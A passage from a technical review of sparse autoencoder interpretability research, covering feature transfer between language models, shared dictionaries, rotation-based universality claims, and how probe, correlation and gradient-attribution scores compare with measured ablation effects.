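A second approach is to fit a function that turns one model's activations into the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant vector, in each direction between a small model $A$ and a larger model $B$:

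$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = P_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow .$$

They trained each map to predict the other model's activations on the same tokens, with a penalty if mapping an activation across and back didn't return the original. They paired each layer of $A$ with the layer of $B$ whose activations were most similar.

These maps can carry an SAE from $A$ to $B$ without any further training. Take an activation from $B$, map it down, apply $A$'s SAE and map the result back up. The latent values are

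$$f = \sigma\big(W^{\text{enc}}(P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow) + b^{\text{enc}}\big) = \sigma\big(W^{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow\, h_B + W^{\text{enc}}b_\downarrow + b^{\text{enc}}\big),$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{h}_B = P_\uparrow(W^{\text{dec}}f + b^{\text{dec}}) + b_\uparrow = P_\uparrow W^{\text{dec}} f + P_\uparrow b^{\text{dec}} + b_\uparrow .$$

This has the same form as an ordinary SAE on $B$, with encoder weights $W^{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow$ and decoder weights $P_\uparrow W^{\text{dec}}$. Each latent keeps its index in the dictionary, but its decoder direction changes from $d$ to $P_\uparrow d$.

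To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran one model up to the chosen layer, then mapped its activation into the other model, which finished the computation. They call this stitching, but unlike SAE stitching, it joins two language models rather than two dictionaries. They also mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space and back. The table shows the resulting next-token loss.

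| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large, down and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Stitching upward gave a loss 11% above that of GPT-2 Medium and 39% above that of Gemma-2-9B. The stitched GPT-2 had almost exactly the same loss as GPT-2 Small alone, which is about as good as one could expect when the small model performs the first half of the computation. The stitched Gemma had a much higher loss than either of its component models, so the later layers of the 9B model evidently couldn't use much of the map's output.

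The round trip is a weaker test of shared features than it appears, because the small model never runs in it. The round trip made GPT-2 Medium only 1.4% worse. This small drop shows that a space with a few hundred fewer dimensions can hold most of what the large model needs, which could be true even if the small model represented quite different things.

A transferred SAE reconstructs the larger model's activations better than a random SAE but worse than one trained on that model. Chen and colleagues give the unexplained variance as "0.21 to 0.42 in Gemma 2B to 9B", which most naturally means that it doubled after the transfer. The maps confine the transferred SAE's decoder directions to a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions, however many latents it has, so it cannot write to at least 1,280 of the 9B model's dimensions. Its encoder can likewise read from at most 2,304 dimensions.

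Transferred SAEs are still useful as starting points. On Pythia-160m, SAEs initialised with transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than randomly initialised SAEs, even counting the computation needed to fit the maps. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved. An SAE trained this way shouldn't count as independent evidence of universality, because its latents began as copies of the small model's and changed less during training than randomly initialised ones.

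Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, transferred unevenly. Chen and colleagues took the average difference between one Gemma model's activations on English text and on text in another language, then used that direction to make the model answer in the other language. After transfer to the other Gemma model, the direction worked about as well as one computed in that model for some languages and hardly at all for others. It tended to work better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. None of these directions came from an SAE, so the results concern the shared space and provide little evidence about particular latents.

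Chen and colleagues also looked at which GPT-2 latents transferred. They rewrote sentences to change the content but keep the structure, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They classified latents that fired on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. For each latent, they multiplied its value by its direct contribution to the score of the actual next token, then correlated this product between the two models. Structural latents mostly transferred fairly well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. This would make sense if larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific concepts, though the classification is noisy.

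A few latents kept a recognisable function after the transfer. One GPT-2 Small latent made an attention head attend to the first token, which effectively switches the head off. The transferred latent did the same to a head in GPT-2 Medium, but also had the opposite effect on attention elsewhere in that model.

Fitted maps support weak universality of the activation spaces. They provide less evidence about dictionaries, because an affine map carries over any direction, whether or not it is a real unit of either model. For example, a merged "blue square" latent would transfer just as well as separate latents for "blue" and "square". A successful map shows that two models represent much of the same information in linearly related ways, but it does not support strong universality because it does not show how either model divides that information into features.

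### Training one dictionary on several models

The third approach trains one shared set of latents across all the models, so latent 500 stands for the same thing in each of them. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several sets of activations. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find differences between models, such as a model and its fine-tuned version. A universal SAE has an encoder and a decoder for each model. In each training batch, one randomly chosen model's encoder computes the latent values, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct that model's activations from them.

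Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended this idea to four language models from different families: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. The models have different tokenizers, so Ognev and colleagues cut each text into the shortest stretches that end at a token boundary in all four, and took each model's activation at the end of each stretch. Each model's encoder then produces a vector of latent values $a_m$. In half the training steps, all four models choose the active latents together:

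$$I = \text{TopK}_k\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right).$$

Dividing by the length of $a_m$ stops the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice. In the other half, one random model chooses for all four, so that the SAE can later work with a single model. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m, \hat{x}_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m \to m'}) + \frac{1}{32}\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

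where $N$ is the number of models and $E$ is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation. The first term rewards each model's latent values for reconstructing its own activations. The second rewards them for reconstructing every other model's activations, after rescaling.

Ognev and colleagues trained the alternatives on the same data. In the table, a loss recovered of 0 means that reconstructions worsen predictions as much as replacing activations with their average (not zeros) does.

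| System | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE, each model choosing alone | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs. The crosscoder's average was low mostly because it explained only 23% of the variance in Gemma-3, compared with about 69% in each of the other models. SharedSAE's latent values were also 1.8 times as correlated between models as those of separate SAEs matched after training.

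The correlations are hard to interpret because the loss pushes the models to agree. Choosing jointly which latents fire can create a high correlation by itself. Suppose the joint choice makes a latent fire on the same 1% of tokens in two models. If its values on those tokens have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each model, but are unrelated between the models, the correlation across all tokens would still be about 0.8.

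Ognev and colleagues therefore also selected latents separately for each model. The median latent still had a correlation of 0.785 between models. For an average token, 59 of the 128 latents selected for each model were common to all four. Selecting separately removes the forced agreement at test time, but each encoder had already learned to select latents that could be used to rebuild the other models' activations. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three measures of sharing, the choice of latents and the correlation of their values.

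Training does not directly target the third measure, whether latents have the same meaning. Only 17.2% of shared descriptions clearly fitted a latent in at least one model. Those that did usually fitted it in the other models too, with an average clarity score of 0.85 across all four. This agreement follows partly from the other two measures, because a description of when a latent fires will fit any model in which it fires on the same text.

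Latents' effects on the output were less similar between models. Scores for how clearly, strongly and specifically latents matched their descriptions correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for effects on the output correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46, depending on how Ognev and colleagues chose the descriptions. A separate test of these effects gave a correlation of 0.48. The researchers conclude that the models use the shared latents in partly different ways.

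Adding new models gives better evidence than testing the original four, because the dictionary was not trained on the new ones. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for each added model. When they left each of the four models out in turn and then added it, its explained variance averaged 97.9% of what its own SAE achieved. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in most layers, reached 97.2%. The new encoder still learned from latents selected using the original models, so its agreement with them was again partly a training target. Adding a language model with random weights would show how much of the success comes from having a flexible decoder and a rich description of the text.

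The share of latents that models appear to have in common also depends on the method. All four models used most SharedSAE latents about equally. The other systems that Ognev and colleagues compared on this measure were trained on the same language models, but for most of their latents, there was at least one pair of models in which one accounted for nearly all of the latent's use. A shared dictionary can therefore support the weak form of universality, by showing that a common sparse description exists, but not the strong form, because its loss favours shared latents and may leave out whatever only one model represents.

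SharedSAE also provides little evidence about model size, because all four original models have about 1 billion parameters and the largest that Ognev and colleagues added has about 2 billion. It compares model families, using English text. Three training runs of SharedSAE agreed to within 0.003 in explained variance, but this doesn't show that they learned the same latents, because separately trained SAEs can reconstruct equally well with different ones.

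### Do features agree up to a random rotation?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the more specific claim that separately trained models of the same design learn the same features in spaces that differ by a random rotation. The main evidence comes from nine training runs of Pythia-70m and several runs of a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets match. A forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, summarises the claim.

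McCann trained an SAE on one Pythia run and applied it to the others. From the second block onward, explained variance was negative on average, meaning the SAE's reconstructions were worse than always predicting the mean activation. McCann then used orthogonal Procrustes, a standard method, to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations on a batch of text. After rotation, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

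As evidence that the rotations are random, McCann reports that the distance between $R$ and the identity matrix $I$ averages 31.99, almost exactly the $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$ expected of a random rotation. For any rotation of $d$ dimensions,

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\operatorname{tr}(R),$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}(R)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The distance is therefore close to 32 whenever the diagonal entries roughly cancel out. The eigenvalues of $R$ also had the distribution expected of a random rotation. But shifting every coordinate along by one place would pass both tests, and there is nothing random about that. McCann rules out reorderings of the coordinates with another test. Together the results show that the axes of the two models are unrelated, which is what one would expect without a privileged basis, but they don't establish that $R$ is uniformly random.

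The bigger problem is that McCann also found close matches without rotating anything. McCann trained a separate SAE on each run, and the best matches between their decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' spaces differ by a random rotation, those cosines should be at chance level, roughly 0.2 or less for dictionaries of this size in 512 dimensions. Clusters of similar directions wouldn't explain the gap, because a random rotation would move the clusters too.

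McCann interprets this to mean that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated spaces. But an SAE's decoder reconstructs the same activations that its encoder reads. If one model's activations are a rotated version of another's, the decoder directions learned from them must also be rotated.

The two findings would be consistent if the SAEs had started from the same random weights and their decoder directions had barely moved. If each trained direction has cosine $c$ with a shared starting direction, and the two SAEs moved away from it in unrelated ways, the cosine between the two trained directions is about $c^2$. A cosine of 0.92 would require each direction to have a cosine of about 0.96 with its starting direction, or an angle of only about 16 degrees.

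McCann doesn't state whether the SAEs shared starting weights, so this explanation is unconfirmed, but several details make it plausible. The Pythia SAEs were trained on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 66,000 tokens, although training may have repeated them many times. An SAE can also be trained with its decoder frozen at random starting values, as in the baselines of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). According to Paulo and Belrose, the use of a single seed for the Gemma Scope SAEs probably helped an earlier study match latents between neighbouring layers.

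Rotating one dictionary by $R$ before computing the cosines would separate the two explanations. If the SAEs learned the same features in rotated spaces, the rotation should raise the cosines from near chance to high. If the agreement comes from shared starting weights, the cosines should start high and drop after the rotation. Retraining the SAEs from different starting weights would be a more direct test.

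Good reconstruction after rotation is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the bracket-matching model, McCann gave the SAE random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and explained variance was still 0.94 to 0.98. The SAE may therefore reconstruct any activations with roughly the right mean and covariance, which the rotation supplies.

Firing patterns are a better test of whether latents carry over between models. When McCann applied an SAE from one Pythia-70m run to another run's activations, the average correlation between a latent's values on the two models was at most 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation. The rotation therefore restores some of the correspondence, but much of it is still missing.

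McCann also recommends rotating steering directions before using them in another model, but the Pythia experiments only show that unrotated directions transfer badly. *Features of SAEs are universal* predicts that rotation will improve transfer. The evidence supports a linear relationship between models of the same size, as in Chen and colleagues' work. It doesn't show that those models' SAE features are the same up to rotation, or cover models of different sizes.

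### An experiment that would isolate model size

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that models' representations become more alike as the models get larger and better trained, even between vision and language models. The extent of this convergence is contested, according to Ognev and colleagues. Lan and colleagues say they don't claim that models converge on universal features.

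Existing comparisons of SAE features can't test the prediction well. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, stitching worked worse between Gemma models than between the much smaller GPT-2 models. But the two families also differ in training data and design, and the Gemma models were stitched about three quarters of the way through instead of in the middle.

Isolating the effect of size would take an experiment with the following design:

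- **Language models:** at least four sizes from one family, all trained on the same text in the same order with the same tokenizer, and at least three training seeds for each size.
- **Layers:** several depths, matched as a proportion of each model's total, since middle layers tend to agree more than early or late ones.
- **SAEs:** at least three seeds for each model and layer, with independent starting weights. Training should continue until the latents settle, which can take much longer than reconstruction.
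- **Dictionary sizes:** some that are the same for every model and some that grow with the model's width. With only the first kind, larger models might lack enough latents. With only the second, differences between models would be mixed up with differences between dictionaries.
- **Matching:** one-to-one, by activation correlation on a large amount of new text, with results for every latent, including those that a filter would remove.

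With three dictionary sizes, this would take 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 SAEs at each depth. The useful result would be the differences among four kinds of comparison.

| Comparison | What can cause a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Same model, different SAE seeds | Randomness in SAE training |
| Same size, different model seeds | The above, plus randomness in model training |
| Different sizes | All of the above, plus model size |
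| Trained model and random-weight model | Shows how much matching the text alone produces |

Suppose 60% of latents matched between SAE seeds on one model, 50% between models of the same size and 48% between models of different sizes. Size would then account for only about two percentage points of the 52% mismatch between sizes. If only 25% matched between sizes, size would matter a great deal. Weak universality would require the match rate between sizes to be well above the rate for random-weight models. Strong universality would predict a match rate of about 60% between models, whether or not they were the same size, but this result would apply only to the features that SAEs find reliably.

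The Pythia family is a natural place to start because it includes models of several sizes trained on the same public dataset, and nine separately trained versions of the 70-million-parameter model are available.

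## Choosing candidate latents, and what correlation leaves undecided

Finding the same latent in several dictionaries or models doesn't show that any of those models uses it. To test that, researchers change the latent's value and measure how the output changes. But a single SAE can have 131,072 latents, and rerunning the model for each one on every prompt is slow. Researchers therefore start with a short list, usually of latents whose activity correlates with the behaviour they want to explain.

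### How researchers find candidates

One approach is to start with a latent and have a person or another language model label it from its top-activating examples, the passages where its value is highest. These passages show little about the latent's weaker activations, which may be most of its activations. The invented chess latent was mislabeled this way.

A label that predicts where the latent fires in new text describes the latent's inputs well. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) point out that even an accurate label doesn't specify what switching the latent off would change in the model's computation. They add that automatic labels are often broad summaries of the surrounding text, and that giving the labelling model more context can make the labels vaguer.

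Another approach starts from a concept or behaviour and ranks latents by how closely they track it. If a latent averages 1.8 on French prompts and 0.2 on others, the class-mean difference is 1.6, although a few very high values could produce the same figure. A rank test is less sensitive to outliers because it uses only the order of the values. Correlation measures how closely the latent's value and a target follow a straight line.

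A sparse probe is a linear model that predicts a target from a small number of latents. If it predicts well on new prompts, those latents contain information about the target. But the language model may not use the information in those latents, and other latents may contain it too.

With only one latent, several of these statistics are versions of the same thing. Let $z$ be the latent's value, $Y$ the target and $r$ their correlation. The slope of a one-latent probe is

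$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(z,Y)}{\operatorname{var}(z)} = r\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_z}.$$

If $Y$ is 1 for a share $p$ of the prompts and 0 for the rest, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the class means. Switching statistics can change the ranking of the latents, but it doesn't provide a new kind of evidence.

The target can also be something the model produces, such as the probability it gives to the right answer. The result is still a correlation, though it seems closer to a causal test.

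### Two latents that always fire together

Suppose two latents always have the same value, and the model's output is simply the value of latent 2.

| Prompt | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Output | Output without latent 1 | Output without latent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Both latents have a correlation of 1 with the output. Removing latent 1 from prompt C doesn't change the output, although a probe on latent 1 has a slope of 1 and so predicts a drop of 3. A probe on both latents can't show which one the output depends on either, because it fits equally well with all its weight on latent 1, all on latent 2, or half on each.

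More prompts won't show which latent affects the output as long as the two keep rising and falling together. A researcher has to find a prompt that separates them, change one of them directly, or look inside the model. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each latent changes, is 0 for latent 1 and 1 for latent 2.

Real SAEs can come close to this situation, because feature splitting and absorption can spread one concept over several latents whose values depend on each other.

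### Attribution

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, turn the example into a general argument. Researchers choose latents by observation and then intervene on them, so Guo and colleagues propose estimating the effect of the intervention itself. Let $H$ be the activations at every token position after the first, $F(H)$ the log-probability of the correct answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to the activations. The attribution of that intervention is

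$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big],$$

where the average is over prompts. If a latent has value 2 on a prompt and the output rises by 0.3 per unit along its decoder direction, removing the latent has an attribution of −0.6 on that prompt. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every latent at once.

A latent's attribution depends on which intervention it estimates. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, while ablation removes the latent's contribution, which varies between prompts and is often zero. Attribution is also only a first-order estimate, so it assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the edit.

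Guo and colleagues prove that observation alone generally can't determine this quantity. The argument has four steps:

1. Take the differences between all the observed activations. Their combinations form a subspace $V$.
2. Choose a direction $v$ perpendicular to $V$ and an observed activation $x_1$, and imagine a second model with output $F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v^\top(x - x_1)$.
3. For every observed activation, $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the extra term is zero. Both models give the same outputs on all the data, and every correlation, rank test and probe comes out the same.
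4. The second model's gradient differs by $t\,v$, which changes the attribution by $t$ times the dot product of $v$ and the average edit. If the average edit lies even partly outside $V$, one can choose $v$ and $t$ to give the attribution any value, positive or negative.

In the two-latent example, every observed activation lies along the direction (1, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, −1). The alternative model's output is $x_2 + t(x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ here are the values of the two latents. Setting $t = 1$ gives a model that depends only on latent 1 and matches the original model's output on every observed prompt.

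The condition about edits outside $V$ is easy to meet with few prompts, since $n$ prompts span at most $n - 1$ dimensions. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most 11, and more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside $V$. That figure is partly due to the small groups, because a larger sample would cover more directions. The proof also assumes black-box access to the model, whereas anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient and rule out the alternatives.

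### Why a probe's prediction can be wrong

A probe becomes a prediction about an intervention when one multiplies its slope by the average change in what it reads. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, $\rho$, and show that its gap from the attribution is always

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e .$$

They give a small example of each term, in which the other two terms are zero.

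| Term | Observed activations | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, $s$ | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term, $c$ | Two equal values | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance, $e$ | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. A probe fits a straight line through the outputs on different prompts, and the slope of that line can differ from the model's sensitivity at each prompt. In the example, the line from −1 to 1 has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

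The omitted-variable term comes from other variables that change with the latent's value. In natural text, the two latents in the example move together, so the probe assigns latent 2's effect to latent 1. The same kind of error can occur across token positions. If a probe reads only the last token and a latent fires only on an earlier one, the probe predicts that removing the latent will have no effect.

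The edit-gradient covariance arises when an edit is largest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive to it. Multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity leaves out this covariance, which is zero for steering because the edit is the same on every prompt. It can be large for ablation, especially when a latent rarely fires.

The probe is sometimes more accurate than attribution. In the last row of the table, setting the activation to 0 changes the output by 0 on one prompt and by −1 on the other, an average of −0.5. The probe predicts this average exactly, while attribution predicts a change twice as large as the actual one because the curve flattens as the activation falls to 0. Only measured interventions can show which prediction works better in real models.

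### Predictions compared with measured effects

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one public SAE on the residual stream. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, and adding and subtracting. They chose candidate latents on 7,063 prompts using FDFI, a published method for scoring feature importance, which here used only activations and outputs. They then measured effects on a separate 1,755 prompts.

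They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Without this grouping, a probe would mostly have measured differences between answers and lengths, which made up 63% to 82% of a typical slope in the pooled data.

For a typical FDFI candidate, the attribution of steering was only 3% to 5% of the probe's slope, so the probe predicted a far larger effect than the gradient did. Setting single latents to zero showed which prediction was closer. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

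| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation with measured effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with measured effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

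The probe did worse than chance at predicting the attribution's sign, largely because it often predicted exactly zero, which counted as wrong. It read only the last token, where many latents don't fire. When Guo and colleagues used probes that averaged over all the prompt's tokens, the zeros nearly disappeared, but the probes still got the sign wrong for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the kind of average.

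The gradient predicted signs better than sizes. In the Gemma models, its correlation with the measured effects was only about 0.6.

Guo and colleagues also steered with 380 latents chosen for their large probe slopes, using very small steps. The attribution was closer than the slope to the measured effect in all 380 cases, and the slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large. This result mostly confirms that the attribution was calculated correctly, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. It is much stronger evidence against using a probe's slope to predict the effect of steering.

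A higher-ranked latent can have a smaller effect on the output than a lower-ranked one. Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Of the 39 latents that FDFI selected for the task, removing the top-ranked one raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The edit for the top-ranked latent was four times as large. The gradient predicted both effects well. For the top-ranked latent it predicted a change of 0.012 standard deviations, and the measured change was 0.015. For the 23rd it predicted 0.224, and the measured change was 0.201.

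Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results. Their rule required attribution to have done better than FDFI, and only one combination of model and task qualified. On two other prompts from the same task, removing the 23rd latent still had the larger effect, but it raised the answer's probability by only 0.014 and 0.007.

Guo and colleagues also made a broader comparison across 28 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they chose up to ten latents with each selection method and zeroed them together on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than the sets chosen by class-mean differences in 24 and by FDFI in 23, though the average advantage over FDFI was within the margin of error.

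This comparison favours attribution, because that method searched for the set with the largest predicted total effect, and the test measured total effect. A large effect on the answer also isn't always what a researcher wants, since a latent that damages every answer would score well.

### When gradients mislead

Researchers used gradients to estimate the effects of interventions well before this study. The standard method, attribution patching, takes the gradient at the original activation $a$ and multiplies it by the change to a new value $a'$. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

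$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{AP}} = (a'-a)^\top \nabla F(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta}_{\text{IG}} = (a'-a)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(a + t(a'-a)\big)\,dt .$$

Suppose the output equals a latent's value up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and the latent's value is 3. The gradient at 3 is 0, so attribution patching predicts that removing the latent will have no effect, but removing it actually changes the output by −1. Integrated gradients uses the average gradient on the path from 3 to 0. The gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of that path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimated change is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

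McCann, who claims in the same work that models' features differ by a rotation, tested attribution patching on Pythia-70m. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with measured effects, compared with 0.98 for integrated gradients, and were 10 to 100 times too small. *Features of SAEs are universal* recommends that researchers stop using attribution patching on fully trained models.

There is little evidence for such a general rule. McCann removed six whole blocks of one model, one at a time, on eight passages of 128 tokens. With six data points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.8. The 0.98 isn't independent support for integrated gradients either, because the exact integral equals the measured change, as McCann acknowledges. It falls short of 1 because McCann approximated the integral with 32 points. For a single component, those 32 gradient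 calculations also take more computation than intervening once.

There is reason to expect gradients to fail on this test. Suppose a block adds $Wh + b$ to the residual stream, where $W$ and $b$ are trained weights and $h$ is the block's internal state. At a minimum of the training loss, small changes to $W$ or $b$ have no first-order effect on the average loss. Shrinking the block's output towards its mean is equivalent to such a change, so a gradient would predict almost no effect, even for a block that the model needs. This argument doesn't apply to gradients of the probability of one answer on a chosen set of prompts.

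Edit size probably matters too. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching for an edit $\delta$ as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \mathcal{H}\,\delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives and the remainder $\Phi$ grows at most with the cube of the edit's size. Suppose a small edit has a predicted effect of 1 and a quadratic error of 0.1. An edit ten times as large has a predicted effect of 10 and a quadratic error of 10. The same gradient is then reliable for the small edit and useless for the large one.

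Guo and colleagues saw this pattern when they steered FDFI's candidates. When the step equaled a latent's highest observed value, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of latents, depending on the model. At five times that step, the share was 65% to 74%. Attribution also became less useful for ranking latents. With small steps, the latent ranked first by attribution had the largest steering response per unit in all 28 combinations of model and task. At the largest step, this was true in only 5, compared with about 3 expected from choosing at random.

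The earlier *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) also fits this explanation. It used attribution patching on single SAE latents in Pythia-70M, the same kind of model that McCann tested. The method was mostly accurate, except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated effects. Marks, Rager and colleagues switched to integrated gradients with ten points, calculated in parallel for latents that didn't depend on one another. The contrast with McCann's results suggests that gradients work for single latents in this model but fail for whole blocks. But the two studies also measured different outputs, so edit size may not be the only cause. A direct test would remove 10%, 50% and 100% of the same block's output and compare each effect with the gradient's prediction.

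Attribution patching can also make large errors on components smaller than a block. Zhang and Wang replaced the outputs of attention heads and MLP components with their values on an altered prompt. Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching's average error on the five most important components was 7% to 69% of the range of measured effects. In one case it ranked a GPT-2 attention head 27th, although its measured effect was the seventh largest. The errors came mostly from nonlinear processing in later layers, so corrections based only on the component didn't work.

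Zhang and Wang propose dividing the size of the quadratic term by the size of the first-order prediction. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the prediction, and the misranked head had a ratio of 1.32. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors over 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had such errors. Adding the quadratic term to the prediction usually reduced the error, but increased it when the edit was too large. In one test on Pythia-410M, the error rose from 22% to 47%, and splitting the edit into five steps brought it down to 18%.

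SAEs add another source of error to predictions of how one latent affects latents in a later layer. In a TopK SAE, a small change can push a latent into or out of the top $k$, making its value jump. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that zeroing one latent changed the set of latents selected by the next layer's SAE in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the latent's value by 10% changed the set in only 19% to 25%.

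The usual gradient method keeps the original selection of latents. On one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, its median error was 0.739 of the true change. Adding the predicted changes and then selecting again reduced the error to 0.121, but it made predictions of the model's output on a grammar task worse. The latents that entered or left the selection implied a larger change in the activation than the model made. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the gradient of the model's output directly, without a second SAE.

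Gradients are therefore useful for listing candidate latents, which should then be tested by intervention. Testing only the highest-ranked latents would miss those that matter despite a near-zero gradient, like the latent in the flat part of the curve. Intervening on a random sample of low-ranked latents as well would give an estimate of how many the list has missed.

### Evidence from the weights

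Liu and Deng look for a latent's role by multiplying its encoder and decoder directions by the model's weight matrices, without running any text through the model.

| SAE direction | Model weights | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Token embeddings | Which input tokens switch the latent on |
| Decoder | Unembedding, which turns the final activation into token scores | Which output tokens the latent makes more likely |
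| Decoder | Queries in the next attention layer | How the latent changes where its own token attends |
| Decoder | Keys in the next attention layer | How the latent changes the attention that its token receives |

For one latent in Gemma-2-9B, the output tokens with the highest scores include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its top ten output tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and it mainly affects a few tokens. About a quarter of latents in the two Gemma models are semantic in this sense. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rises from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. The exact shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same when they varied the cutoffs.

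They then tested the output predictions by zeroing 100 semantic latents per layer and comparing each with a non-semantic latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of about the same length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, zeroing the semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than zeroing the non-semantic one did. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. They ran this test on the prompt that activated each semantic latent most strongly, so typical effects are probably smaller. The result is also nearly guaranteed in the last layers, because little processing remains between the latent and the output.

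The attention results are more informative, because a latent's top-activating examples give little indication of its effect on attention. Liu and Deng chose latents that seemed likely, from their weights, to strongly influence the next layer's queries or keys. Removing a latent chosen for its influence on queries typically changed the relevant attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison latent. For latents chosen for their influence on keys, the change was typically 9 to 37 times as large.

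Weights can distinguish latents that always fire together. In the two-latent example, they would show that nothing reads latent 1. In a real model, though, these four calculations cover only direct routes to the output and to the next attention layer, so a latent with low scores on all of them may still act through an MLP or a later layer. High scores can also mislead, because some of a latent's weights may only be interference, as Bricken and colleagues found with the two *PLOS ONE* latents.

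The weights can also help researchers choose what to measure in an intervention. If a latent mainly changes the keys in the next layer, removing it may barely change the prediction at its own token, and the effect may appear only when later tokens attend to that position.

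## Removing a latent to test whether the model needs it

Ablation is the most direct way to test whether a model needs a latent. It removes the latent's contribution while the model runs. The edit is simple, but both small and large effects can have several explanations.

### The procedure

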